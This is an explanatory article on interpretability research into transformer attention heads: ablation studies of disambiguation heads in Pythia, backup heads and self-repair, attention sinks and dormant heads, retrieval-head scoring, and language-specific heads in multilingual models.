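The sentences in a pair are identical up to the cue, apart from an occasional switch between "a" and "an", and nothing after the noun can affect the noun's vector. Any difference between the noun's two vectors must therefore come from the cue, and only attention heads can have moved that information to the noun. The pairs with the same meaning help to show whether the difference reflects meaning or only wording, since "fruit bat" and "furry bat" differ by one word, as do "fruit bat" and "wooden bat", but only "wooden" changes the meaning of "bat".

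For every pair and every layer, Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. They measured disambiguation by R², the share of the variation in human ratings that a linear regression on these distances accounts for. Pythia-14M reached only 0.15, in layer 3, while Pythia-410M reached 0.52, in layer 24, its last. Agreement among the human raters corresponds to 0.64, so the larger model comes fairly close to human performance. The heads in the smaller model contribute to disambiguation, but the model as a whole can barely do it.

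### Following the heads through training

To find candidate heads, Rivière and Trott ran each sentence separately and recorded how much attention each head directed from the noun to the cue. In Pythia-14M, head 2 in layer 3, labelled (3,2), had the highest average. It directed 0.76 of its attention from the noun to the cue, 3.7 standard deviations above the average head.

They then repeated the measurements on 154 saved copies of Pythia-14M and 20 of Pythia-410M. In the smaller model, R² rose sharply around training steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, it was close to its final value. For each head, they tested whether its attention to the cue rose and fell with R² across the saved copies. Because some heads would match by chance, they limited the expected share of false discoveries. The relationship was strong for heads (3,2) and (3,1) in Pythia-14M, and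 generally strongest in layer 1 in Pythia-410M.

Changes in some heads' attention accounted for as much as 77% of the variation in R² over training, but in Pythia-14M the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85%. Anything a model learns at around the same time will track R². For example, Rivière and Trott found that Pythia-14M's preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" also rose in stages, at training steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. The correction for multiple comparisons protects against chance matches, but not against matches that come from shared timing. Successive copies of the same model are also not independent observations. The matching is therefore useful mainly for choosing which heads to test.

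### Three controls on the attention pattern

Every cue in the noun sentences comes immediately before its noun, so a head that always attends to the preceding word would look like a head that finds cues. As a first control, Rivière and Trott measured each head's average attention from every token in the sentence to the token before it, then subtracted this from the head's attention to the cue. For example, if a head's attention to the cue was 0.76 and its average attention to the preceding token was 0.60, 0.16 would remain.

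Heads (3,1) and (3,2) both attended to the cue significantly more than this baseline at some points in training, but of the two, only (3,2) still did at the end. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed this test. Subtracting the baseline rules out heads that attend equally to any preceding word. But the baseline average includes pairs such as "She liked" and "liked the", so a head could pass just because it attends to the preceding word more strongly from nouns, or when that word is an adjective.

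The second control moved the cue away from the noun by inserting a phrase with little meaning, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In these 310 sentences, head (3,2) attended mainly to "of". It seems to select the preceding word by position, with some extra attention when that word is a modifier. Head (3,1) still attended to the cue, but neither head passed both controls at the end of training. Several heads in Pythia-410M, including (1,14) and (6,4), still attended to the cue.

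Head (3,2) could still pick up some information about "friendly" from the vector for "of" if heads in layers 1 and 2 had already copied it there. The attention pattern cannot show whether this happened.

The third control used 360 sentences in which the cue was not a modifier. In some, a verb settled the meaning of a noun ("He polished the case", "He filed the case"). In others, a noun settled the meaning of a verb ("The glass was broken", "The promise was broken"). In Pythia-14M, the heads that attended to these cues were almost entirely different from those that attended to modifiers. Most were in layer 6, and they differed between verb cues and noun cues. In Pythia-410M, heads (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) attended to the cue whatever its part of speech, although they attended more to some parts of speech than others.

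Besides changing the part of speech, this control puts "the" or "was" between the two words, and in some sentences the ambiguous word is a verb. Head (3,2) had already failed when the cue was further away, so its failure here adds little. Head (3,1) still worked with the extra distance in "friendly sort of lamb", so its failure here is more informative and suggests that it depends on the grammatical relation between a modifier and its noun.

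Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model may have room for heads with more abstract functions. This is speculative because they compared only two models, but the attention patterns suggest that some heads in Pythia-410M link an ambiguous word to its cue across several sentence types.

### Removing the heads' choice of tokens

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) shows why these attention patterns need a further test. In the model it examines, which makes predictions from tables of data rather than text, two first-layer heads concentrated their attention to the same degree, but only one had a large effect when ablated.

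Rivière and Trott set a head's query and key matrices to zero, which makes all its attention scores equal, so the softmax spreads its attention evenly over the noun and every earlier token. If "She liked the marinated lamb" is five tokens long, the weight on the cue "marinated" in head (3,2) falls from about 0.76 to 0.20. The head's output still contains some information about the cue, so this intervention is milder than replacing the whole output with zeros. In a second version, they restored the two matrices to their values at the first training step.

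Rivière and Trott compared the target heads with control heads from the same layer. For Pythia-14M, the controls were heads (3,3) and (3,4), whose attention to the cue had not risen with R². For Pythia-410M, they gave every head a combined score based on its match with R² over training, its result in the subtraction test, and its attention to the cue in the modified sentences. They selected the six top-scoring heads, all in layers 1 to 6, and paired each with a lower-scoring head in the same layer.

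In Pythia-14M, setting the target heads' matrices to zero reduced R² by 0.03 more than doing the same to the control heads. Relative to the intact model's R², the extra loss was 21 percentage points. With the matrices restored to their early values, the figures were 0.05 and 33 points. Head (3,1) mattered more early in training and head (3,2) later. By the end, ablating (3,2) alone did nearly as much damage in layer 3 as ablating both. So Pythia-14M relied most on the head that could not find the cue in "friendly sort of lamb", but Rivière and Trott measured R² only on the original sentences, where attending to the preceding word is enough.

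In Pythia-410M, the extra loss averaged about 0.001 across the layers, roughly 30 times smaller than in the 14M model. It appeared mainly in the first 12 layers and was absent from layer 24, where R² was highest. The comparison is rough because the 14M figure appears to come from layer 3 alone, and some of the 14M ablations affected two heads at once.

The control heads rule out that damaging any head in the layer would have the same effect. However, they are matched to head (3,2) only loosely, by layer. Head (3,2) may be more important than its neighbours for processing text in general, in which case ablating it would do more damage to almost any measure. To show that the effect is selective, researchers would also need to measure the damage in contexts with no ambiguous noun.

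### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

The weak result in Pythia-410M could mean that the target heads contribute little to disambiguation, or that other heads can do the same job. If two heads both copy information from "marinated" to "lamb", and either copy is enough, then disambiguation fails only when both are removed. A researcher who ablates them one at a time will see no effect, so both will look irrelevant. Rivière and Trott describe their 410M result as the effect of losing a single head out of 384, and suggest that the heads' functions overlap. Heads in later layers can also recover the information. For example, a head in layer 10 can attend from the noun to the cue again.

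*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found a case of self-repair in GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying of that name. Removing all three reduced the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%, because other heads, which the paper calls backup name mover heads, made up for most of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers when models recalled facts.

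In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these backups. They measure how much damage ablating each remaining head does, first in the intact model and then after removing the three main heads. Ablating a backup should do much more damage in the second case. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation of single heads. They also proved that measuring each head's activity and ablation effect in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

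Gong and colleagues used much stricter controls than heads matched only by layer. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed rather than on how much their removal disturbed the model. A similar search would be difficult in Pythia-14M, which has only 24 heads, but Pythia-410M has enough.

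It is less clear how common this compensation is in ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several models, including Pythia-410M. Ablating many of the later-layer heads changed the correct token's logit by less than their direct contributions implied, but the amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and predictions sometimes improved. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, even without a backup head.

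In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether backups switch on at all, arguing that some later components oppose an earlier component's signal all the time. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting 0.4. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6. The later component has only stopped subtracting, but the smaller drop makes it look like a backup that has switched on.

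To distinguish these explanations, Ahmad and colleagues reduced the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They described the later component's contribution with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 when the model runs normally, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 when it favours the wrong answer. The term "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to it. A negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until the signal has fallen far enough, then rise. In tests of true and false statements across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 downstream components followed a straight line, and 52 of those opposed the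 signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task also followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

If this explanation is right, the small effect of ablating a head correctly measures its net contribution to the working model, even though its direct contribution is larger. If a dormant backup takes over instead, the small effect understates what the head was doing before the ablation. There is no direct evidence for either explanation for Rivière and Trott's heads, because these later studies examined other tasks or other heads. A useful next experiment would be to ablate all six target heads in Pythia-410M together, then look for other heads whose ablation has become more damaging.

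R² may also miss part of the effect, since it depends on distances between vectors. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for an ambiguous word in two contexts were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the models' next-token predictions differed most in the final layers. When the researchers moved a late-layer vector from one context into the other, the predictions changed accordingly, so the vectors still carried the distinction.

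An R² from layer 24 could therefore stay the same while the model's predictions got worse. This is only a possibility, because R² depends on the order and spacing of the distances across pairs, not on their overall size, and layer 24 had the highest R² in Pythia-410M. Measuring the loss on the words that follow the noun would test this more directly.

### Other training runs

Rivière and Trott repeated the first stage of the analysis on nine more versions of Pythia-14M, trained from different random seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who released the models in *PolyPythias*, report that both the starting parameters and the composition of the training batches vary between seeds. Rivière and Trott describe the sequence of batches as identical across these runs. The replication is therefore a slightly harder test than they suggest, but it cannot separate the effects of the two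 changes.

In every run, R² rose sharply at similar points, and attention to the cue changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the other half. Its position therefore depends partly on chance during training. Because a label such as (3,2) may not refer to the corresponding head in another run, researchers have to identify that head by its behaviour.

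Other models vary in a similar way. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 versions of each of several small GPT-style models and compared the heads' attention patterns on the same prompts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another version. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.7 in layer 5. Across the models, heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and their closest matches were more often in a neighbouring layer.

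The nine extra runs show that a head with strong attention to the cue appears reliably, but Rivière and Trott did not apply the other controls or the ablations to them. Attention to the preceding word could explain the result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured that behaviour in the same family of models, using ordinary stories instead of sentences with ambiguous nouns. Heads that attend to the preceding token emerged at around step 1,000, and in Pythia-14M they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4. They match the supposed disambiguation heads in timing and layer, so many of them may be the same heads.

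### Ambiguous nouns or any noun with a modifier?

None of these experiments compares ambiguous nouns with unambiguous ones. Rivière and Trott acknowledge that their heads might respond to any noun with a modifier, and suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", which has the same cue but an unambiguous noun. If a head attends to "marinated" equally strongly from both nouns, its attention does not depend on ambiguity.

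Adding a modifier that doesn't settle the meaning, such as "expensive", would make the comparison more informative. A head that links modifiers to nouns in general should respond similarly to "marinated lamb", "marinated pork", "expensive lamb" and "expensive pork". A head that responds to ambiguity should attend more to the modifier in both "lamb" phrases than in the "pork" phrases. A head that finds words that settle a meaning should attend most to the modifier in "marinated lamb". Researchers would need many such sets, with nouns matched for frequency and number of tokens, because "lamb" and "pork" differ in more than ambiguity.

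The ablation would also need a different measure, because people would rate almost every pair of sentences about pork as highly related, leaving R² with little variation to explain. The loss on the words after the noun would work for both ambiguous and unambiguous nouns. If ablating head (3,2) raised this loss as much after "marinated pork" as after "marinated lamb", the head's function would be to pass information from a modifier to its noun, whether or not the noun was ambiguous.

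## A head that is active on code and idle on prose

The contrasts so far have depended on a phrase or a single word, but researchers can also compare two whole kinds of text. A head in Meta's Llama 2 7B is a well-known example. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, ran the model on GitHub code and Wikipedia articles. On the articles, head 25 in layer 16 (counting from zero) put most of its attention on the first token, a marker that begins every text. On code, it attended to many other tokens, in varied patterns.

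The published attention maps show only three randomly chosen samples from each source, so they illustrate the difference but don't establish how consistent it is. The ablation is better evidence. Guo and colleagues set the head's value vectors to zero, which removes its output, and found that the loss rose substantially on GitHub text and hardly at all on Wikipedia text.

The Wikipedia half of this experiment is less informative than the GitHub half. If the head's output on prose is already close to zero, replacing it with zero changes almost nothing, so the small effect doesn't show whether activity in the head would hurt the model's performance on prose. Inserting the head's typical output on code while the model processes a Wikipedia article would test that.

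Guo and colleagues report that many heads are active on some inputs and idle on others, and that they chose head 25 because its activity was easy to describe. Two other heads in the same layer are harder to interpret. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub, while head 20's activity varies from text to text with no visible difference between the two sources. Head 25 is therefore probably not typical.

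### How a head switches itself off

A head's softmax weights must add up to one, so its output can't simply be switched off. Spreading the weights evenly over 200 tokens would add the average of 200 value vectors to the residual stream, and that average is generally not zero. The head can instead add almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on an attention sink, whose value vector has a very small norm.

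For example, suppose the first of 200 tokens has a score of 8 and the others have scores of 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.94, and the others share the remaining 0.06. If the first token's value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 2, the weighted sum has a length of at most 0.17, compared with at most 2 without the sink.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe this as a volume control. If $s$ is the sink and its value vector is close to zero, the head output is approximately

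$$h_t \approx (1 - A_{t,s}) \; W_O \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{t,j}\, v_j$$

where $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The sum is what the head would contribute if the sink were absent, and the factor $1 - A_{t,s}$ turns it up or down. In the example above, the factor is 0.06.

To study how training produces this behaviour, Guo and colleagues designed a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Its vocabulary has 64 tokens, and each sequence starts with a marker. After most tokens, the next one is drawn at random, based on how often one character follows another in Shakespeare. Three tokens, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "o" followed by "t" leads to another "o".

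The trained model had one attention head and one multi-layer perceptron. The perceptron can learn the random transitions because they depend only on the current token. Copying requires information from the previous token, which only the head can supply. On trigger tokens, the head attended to the previous token. On other tokens, it mostly attended to the starting marker, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Zeroing the head made copying worse than random guessing but left the other predictions unaffected, while zeroing the perceptron had roughly the opposite effect.

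The model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but attention to the starting marker kept rising and the marker's value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. While the marker's value vector is short, moving attention to it reduces the unwanted contributions from other tokens. Once the marker receives a lot of attention, any remaining value would disturb many predictions, so training shortens the vector further. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with ReLU, which lets every weight be zero, the model learned the task without a sink.

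*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves part of this explanation for a related task in which a head must act only when a trigger appears. At least one layer of a softmax model must put nearly all its attention on the starting marker at some non-trigger position, whereas ReLU attention can solve the task without doing so. The paper uses head 25 as a real example of the behaviour, but the theorem doesn't identify what triggers that head.

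The toy head switches on and off from one token to the next, which suggests another explanation for the difference between GitHub and Wikipedia. Head 25 might respond to particular tokens that are common in code and rare in prose. If it were active on 40% of code tokens and 1% of prose tokens, and removing it raised the loss by 0.5 wherever it was active, the average loss would rise by 0.2 on code and 0.005 on prose. The head would look specialised in code, even though it did the same thing in both kinds of text. Reporting the loss at each token, instead of the average, would help distinguish these possibilities.

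### When attention to a sink does not mean idleness

A sink pattern alone is weak evidence that a head is idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two mechanisms that look the same in an attention map. In the first, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In the second, which they call broadcasting, the sink's value vector has ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

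They found both in models that process images. Setting the sink's value vector to zero barely changed the model's later representations in the first case, but changed them substantially in the second. Giving a near-zero sink an ordinary value vector was also disruptive, which suggests those heads needed to stay inactive. This is close to the missing test for head 25, but language models may behave differently.

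*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in language models that also handle sound and video. Removing heads with similarly high attention to sinks improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others. Removing the sink token is also different from removing the heads that attend to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting the starting marker can badly damage a model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

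The location of the sink varies too. Llama 2 often has two sinks, the starting marker and the first delimiter, such as a full stop. If a head gives them weights of 0.50 and 0.45, and both have value vectors near zero, the head is almost idle. A researcher who looked only at the first token would conclude that the other half of the head's attention was useful. Some newer models don't need a sink token. According to Fu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which absorbs unwanted weight, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate. In those models, low attention to the first token doesn't show that a head is active.

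### Which heads can a model do without?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested different definitions of an idle head by removing the heads that each one identified. The first version of the paper compared two definitions, and a later revision compared 12 scores on 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The most familiar score is the average attention to the first token over a text of $N$ tokens:

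$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_{t,1}$$

A head counts as idle if $F$ is above a chosen threshold. The score that worked best overall instead measures the length of the head's output. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the weighted sum of value vectors in head $i$ at token $t$, before the output matrix. The normalised output score divides its average length by the average for all $H$ heads in the layer:

$$R_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \bar{z}_k}, \qquad \bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert z_{i,t} \rVert$$

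Here a head counts as idle if its score is below the threshold. Measuring the output after the output matrix gave similar results in three models.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed the selected heads while the models answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each score, they found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The average was 4.61% for first-token attention and 12.18% for the best of the other scores, so first-token attention missed more than 7% of the heads. The normalised output score was the best of the 12 in eight of the 14 models. First-token attention was best in three, but it did particularly badly in the OLMo 2 family, which often uses additional sinks. In one of those models, they could zero only 1.46% of heads using first-token attention, compared with 19.54% using the best alternative.

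The averages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they compare one fixed score with whichever of the other 11 did best in each model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also selected the 12% of heads afresh for each question, so a head that was removable on a history question might be needed on a programming question. Accuracy is a coarse measure, since removing a head can lower the probability of the right answer without changing the model's answer. The loss, which Guo and colleagues measured, would reflect that drop.

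The thresholds for first-token attention also shifted between datasets. To label 15% of heads as idle in one OLMo 2 model, the threshold was 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The thresholds for the normalised output score differed less, at 0.457 and 0.435. Text length may explain part of the shift in first-token attention, which tends to fall as a text gets longer and attention is spread over more tokens. A comparison of code with prose should therefore use samples with the same number of tokens.

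The normalised output score has the same weakness as Neo and colleagues' moving cut-off, because it depends on the other heads in the layer. If the other heads' outputs are longer on code than on prose, a head can count as idle on code even though its own output is as long on code as on prose. A researcher should therefore report the unnormalised lengths as well.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

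The length of a head's output doesn't reflect its direction, so a head can produce a long output that contributes nothing to the model's prediction. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) addresses this problem for retrieval heads, which bring information forward from earlier in a long text. Earlier methods selected heads whose most-attended token matched the token the model produced next. This finds heads that copy words, but it can miss heads that help produce an answer from the meaning of a passage.

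Their score is a version of the projection measure. When the model is about to produce the correct answer token $y$, the contribution from token $j$ through a given head is

$$\phi_{t,j} = u_y \cdot \left(A_{t,j}\, W_O v_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of $y$. The score adds up the contributions from the passage that contains the answer, then subtracts the contributions from the rest of the text, scaled down to a passage of the same length:

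$$S_t = \sum_{j \in P} \phi_{t,j} \; - \; \frac{m}{N-m} \sum_{j \notin P} \phi_{t,j}$$

Here $P$ is the passage, $m$ is its length and $N$ is the length of the whole text. The final score is the average of $S_t$ over all the correct answer tokens. The subtraction removes the effect of a head that promotes the answer equally from anywhere in the text.

The paper illustrates the difference between a head's attention weight and its effect on the answer with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki", the name of a person in the same passage. One has an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so it contributes nothing to the answer. The other has a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki", so ranking the heads by attention weight would put the wrong one first.

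Gema and colleagues tested the score on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions that share little or no wording with the relevant passage. They ablated heads by replacing their queries with an average query. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292, and ablating random heads barely changed it. The effect was selective, since performance on simple arithmetic and recall of facts stayed near its original level.

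Because the score selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, removing them might lower accuracy whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated heads with equally large contributions that came mainly from outside the relevant passage, which did little damage. In another control, they replaced the projection $\phi$ with attention weights but still compared the passage with the rest of the text. The projection did better in three models and about equally well in two, while in Gemma-3-27B the attention version found heads whose removal did more damage. Much of the improvement over earlier methods may therefore come from comparing the passage with its surroundings, although the projection gave more reliable results across models.

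*HeadMem* (2026) reports the same limitation. Its retrieval heads looked up the question's words in the text and missed evidence that shared no token with the question. In Llama and Mistral models, they behaved much like induction heads. They were still important, since masking 16 of them cut the Llama model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4.

The projection could be adapted to head 25 because the next token in ordinary text is always known. A researcher could project the head's output onto the direction for each next token and compare the results on code and prose. This would show which tokens the head directly promotes, such as closing brackets or variable names. But it would miss any effect that passes through later layers, which matters because head 25 is only about halfway through the model.

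### How precisely a head's weights must be set

Another way to compare heads on code and other text is to disturb a head's trained weights slightly, instead of removing its output. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how much such disturbances raise the loss on a chosen kind of text. Their estimate is

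$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(u^*, v)\right] - \ell(u^*, v^*)\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the head's trained weights, $u^*$ is all the other weights, which stay fixed, and $\ell$ is the loss on that kind of text. The average is over random settings $v$ close to $v^*$, with settings that give a lower loss more likely to be included. The factor $n\beta$ sets the scale. A high value means that the weights must be set precisely to predict that text well. The researchers interpret it as the amount of information in the head about the patterns in the text.

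Wang and colleagues applied this to a small model with two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. Two induction heads in the second layer had almost identical coefficients on the general training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on GitHub code. They predicted that this head had specialised further, in the kinds of repetition common in code. To check, they ablated each head and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters.

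The method separated two heads that share a basic function, and an ordinary ablation gave the result some support. But the evidence comes from a very small model, and the estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the coefficients more than their exact values. The ablation also raises a doubt about the label, because a head that handles repeated punctuation would look like a code head on GitHub even if it did not respond to code as such.

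### What differs between code and prose

The same doubt applies to head 25. A file from GitHub differs from a Wikipedia article in vocabulary, indentation, repetition, punctuation and topic. Code reuses variable names, nests brackets and starts many lines with spaces. Any of these features could activate a head, and each also occurs outside code. Poems have indented lines, legal contracts repeat defined terms, and reference lists are full of brackets and colons.

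Punctuation can also affect the measurement. Guo and colleagues suggest that a full stop can act as a sink in prose because it carries little meaning there, whereas delimiters in code carry a lot. They speculate that this is why Llama 3.1 (about 17% code in its training data) uses one sink on prose and Llama 2 (at most 8%) uses two. If so, a head's attention to the first token could differ between code and prose partly because the second sink is available only in prose.

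Narrower contrasts would change one feature at a time. The table lists a possible contrast for each explanation and the result that would support it.

| Possible cause of activity | Texts to compare | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Encyclopedia articles about programming and about rivers, both without code | More active on programming |
| Vocabulary | English sentences with and without words such as "return", "while" and "class" | More active with those words |
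| Indentation | A JavaScript program with its normal layout and with the leading spaces removed | Less active without the spaces |
| Repetition | A program with recurring variable names and a copy with a new name at every occurrence | Less active on the copy |
| Punctuation | A list of prices in a sentence and the same list with brackets, colons and quotation marks | More active with the punctuation |
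| Order of the code | A program and the same tokens shuffled within each line | Less active after shuffling |

JavaScript suits the indentation test because brackets mark where its blocks begin and end, so the program still works without leading spaces. In Python, removing them would change or break the program. Each edit also changes more than the feature it targets. Renaming every variable makes the text harder to predict, and removing spaces shortens it, so a researcher should check that the edited texts still have similar lengths and baseline losses. A head may also depend on a combination of features. For example, it might respond only to repeated names inside brackets, in which case removing either the repetition or the brackets would make it inactive.

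Comments in source files are a more natural contrast. A comment such as "add the tax to the total" is ordinary English, but it shares its topic and often its vocabulary with the code around it. If head 25 goes idle inside comments and becomes active again on the next line of code, it is responding to the local form of the text rather than the topic of the file. Code samples inside Wikipedia articles would provide the same test in reverse.

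Ablation could then show how much the head contributes to the same prediction in both kinds of text. Closing brackets would be a suitable test, since they appear in code and in phrases such as "(born 1912)", and Wang and colleagues found heads in their small model that help to match brackets. If removing head 25 raised the loss at closing brackets by a similar amount on GitHub and Wikipedia, its apparent preference for code could just reflect the fact that code contains more brackets.

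## Heads that matter for one language more than another

A multilingual model uses the same heads for all its languages, but some may matter mainly for one language. Early studies looked for such heads in dedicated translation models. In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) ranked the heads of a model that translates several languages into one, and found that the most important heads were very similar for every language pair. *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) also scored heads separately for each language pair and used the overlap between the top heads to judge how much the pairs share.

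In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to general-purpose language models. They reported both language-general heads, which matter for every language tested, and language-specific heads, which matter especially for one. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which was optimised for 23 languages.

### Estimating the effect of removing a head

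Liu and colleagues attach a gate $m_i$ to each head $i$. The gate is a number that multiplies the head's output, so 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. The head's importance for language $c$ is the average rise in loss when its gate closes:

$$I_c(i) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L_x(m_i = 0) - L_x(m_i = 1)\right]$$

Here $L_x$ is the loss on text $x$, and the average is over texts in language $c$. Aya-23-8B has 1,024 heads, so measuring this directly would take 1,024 extra runs over the texts for each language. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the slope of the loss instead. If $g_i(x)$ is the slope $\partial L_x / \partial m_i$ when the gate is at 1, and the loss follows a straight line down to 0, then

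$$L_x(m_i = 0) \approx L_x(m_i = 1) - g_i(x)$$

Removing the head therefore changes the loss by about $-g_i(x)$. For example, a slope of −0.2 means the head is helping, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.2. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes for all the heads.

The final score, which Liu and colleagues call LAHIS (Language Attention Head Importance Scores), counts a text only if its slope is negative:

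$$\text{LAHIS}_c(i) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\left|m_i\, g_i(x)\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left(g_i(x) < 0\right)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 when the slope is negative and 0 otherwise, so the score counts the texts on which a head helps and ignores those on which it does harm. Suppose one head has a slope of −0.15 on each of two texts, while another has −0.30 on the first and +0.30 on the second. Both score 0.15, even though removing the second head should leave the average loss unchanged.

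The straight-line approximation also introduces error. It works well when the head is weakened slightly, but removing the head closes the gate completely, and the loss may level off or rise faster as the gate closes.

LAHIS compares estimated effects rather than raw activity. By the chain rule, the slope is the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, summed over the tokens. A head could therefore produce outputs of equal norm on Hindi and Portuguese but score much higher on Hindi because later layers use its output more there.

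### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Liu and colleagues computed the scores on Wikipedia articles, using hundreds of thousands of tokens per language. A few heads, mostly in the lower layers, scored much higher than the rest.

The study identified language-general heads by taking the top 4% of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19% in Llama, then keeping those that appeared in every language's list. This left about 1% of Aya's heads and 5% of Llama's. Removing these heads made the models' summaries of news articles worse. Aya's average BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference summary, fell from 78.5 to 66.2, and Llama's fell from 66.3 to 49.6. Removing the same number of random heads changed the averages by less than 1 point.

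Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the damage was uneven. In Aya, the Indonesian score fell by 20.4 points but the Hindi score by only 1.7. A "general" head therefore scores highly in every language tested, but those languages don't necessarily rely on it equally.

To select language-specific heads, they took the top 2% for each language (about 20 heads in Aya) and excluded the language-general ones. They then removed the language-specific heads and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated from the perplexities, is the rise in loss after removing the language's own heads.

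| Model | Language | Intact model | Random heads removed | Language's own heads removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 0.16 |
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 0.49 |
| Aya-23-8B | Hindi | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 0.34 |
| Aya-23-8B | Portuguese | 11.2 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 | 0.18 |
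| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | Vietnamese | 5.14 | 5.20 | 8.91 | 0.55 |

In every language and model tested, removing the heads that scored highest for a language did more damage than removing random heads. But any head that matters for text in general would easily pass this test too, so it doesn't show that the heads are specific to one language. The random heads also come from all over the model, while the high-scoring ones are mostly in the lower layers.

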